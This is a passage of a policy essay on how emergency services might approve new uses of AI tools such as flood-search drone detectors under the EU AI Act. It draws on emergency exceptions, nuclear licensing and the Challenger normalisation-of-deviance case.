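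Spain closed its AI sandbox in June 2026, after receiving 44 applications and spending about €4.3 million (Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026)). Participants received training and advice, adapted their systems, and were checked against the Act. The government called the programme a success, but the results it announced were mainly technical guides. These help with compliance, but a fire chief can't use them to find out how often a product fails.

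Other countries now have until 2 August 2027 to set up national sandboxes, a year longer than they originally had, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). New common rules limit sandbox entry to systems that are not yet on the market or have changed substantially, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*. A fire service that wants to use its existing detector, unchanged, for floods might therefore not qualify.

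The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. For call classifiers and other systems in Annex III, Article 60 allows such tests outside a sandbox for up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. A service with 20 cases a day could complete 3,000 cases without a failure within the first six months, but would need the extension if it had one failure.

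A testing rule, *Article 60a*, now also covers vehicles, drones and other products under separate sector laws. The tests must follow the applicable sector law as well. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the extended rules to 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how many developers will use them.

Once a high-risk system is on the market, the Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As in the United States, a developer can avoid a new assessment by describing changes in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A developer could write "periodic retraining on new data" and not find out for years whether that was enough. No one will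 know how many developers use this option until the high-risk duties start to apply.

This rule may also not cover growth in scale. A dispatch company that extends its classifier from one city to forty hasn't obviously changed the software or its purpose, but one fault could now delay ambulances in all forty. Neither the American nor the European route provides a way for a crew to get a new use approved in the middle of the night.

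### An exception for emergencies

US nuclear regulation has a good model for that situation. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action that complies with them is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must notify the regulator within an hour.

Article 46 of the AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. When there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, civil protection authorities may start using a system that hasn't passed its assessment, but they must request authorisation without undue delay, during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the outputs.

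A fire service could let the incident commander approve a new use as an exception. The drone officer should first tell the commander which limit the new use would break. The commander should agree only if someone's life is in danger, no approved method is likely to reach them in time, and a wrong output won't replace a check that the crews already make. The exception shouldn't override fixed safety functions such as the latch lock, and it can't suspend aviation law.

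The approval should cover one task at one incident and expire when the incident ends or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. If the flood lasts longer, a duty officer who isn't working on the incident can renew it once. The 12-hour limit is a judgement, chosen so that a new shift has to reconsider the approval. The drone officer records the reason, the broken limit and the expiry time, which should take less than a minute by radio.

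At the river, the commander could then let the drone fly. People watch the raw video, and a crew checks every place where the detector draws a box. Streets without a box stay on the list to search. The service gets extra help with the search, and nobody skips a house because the untested detector drew no box there. If heavy radio traffic keeps everyone from watching the video, the third condition still holds as long as the crews keep searching every street.

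Within a week, an officer from outside the drone unit should review the recordings, including those of cases that ended well, to find what the detector missed. The fire chief then either bans the use or sends it to step 1 of the approval process. Until that decision, only the chief may allow the same exception again.

### When exceptions become routine

The obvious objection to requiring approval is that people will die while officers complete the paperwork. Improvisation helped the fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied, and users often discover good ideas because they face the problem themselves. A slow process can also lead people to hide new uses, since a call-taker who expects to wait six months for an answer may use a chatbot without telling anyone.

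Medicine has tried a freer system, in which US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. This has helped many patients for whom no approved drug existed. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Some of these treatments may have worked anyway, but once doctors could prescribe them freely, nobody had much reason to test them.

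The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more dangerous version, which she called the *normalisation of deviance*, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). From 1981 onwards, engineers found that hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this damage, but after each analysis they judged the risk acceptable and treated such damage as normal on later flights. On a cold morning in January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people on board.

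Her account suggests that an approval process alone won't solve the problem. People at NASA mostly followed their procedures, and they repeatedly accepted the damage in formal reviews. The fire service could make the same mistake while following its own procedures correctly. After one successful flood search, the second gets less discussion. By the fifth, somebody leaves a street for later because the detector drew no box there, and the reviewer compares this with the fourth search, where doing the same seemed to cause no harm.

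Vaughan's argument rests mainly on one organisation, and hindsight makes a series of small decisions look more ominous than it did at the time. Many exceptions also become good standard practice. Still, the objection about delay is strongest during an incident, when the emergency exception already addresses most of it. The objection is much weaker between incidents, when the service has months to test the detector over water and no good reason to keep treating each flood as unexpected.

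The fire service can quickly approve uses that only add information, but require all seven steps before the component replaces a search, a second opinion or a person watching the video. The reviewer should always compare an exception with the original operating limits, not with the last exception. It also helps to count how often an exception is used. After a third flood search under the exception in one year, for example, the service could suspend it for floods until the chief approves the use through the normal steps or rejects it.
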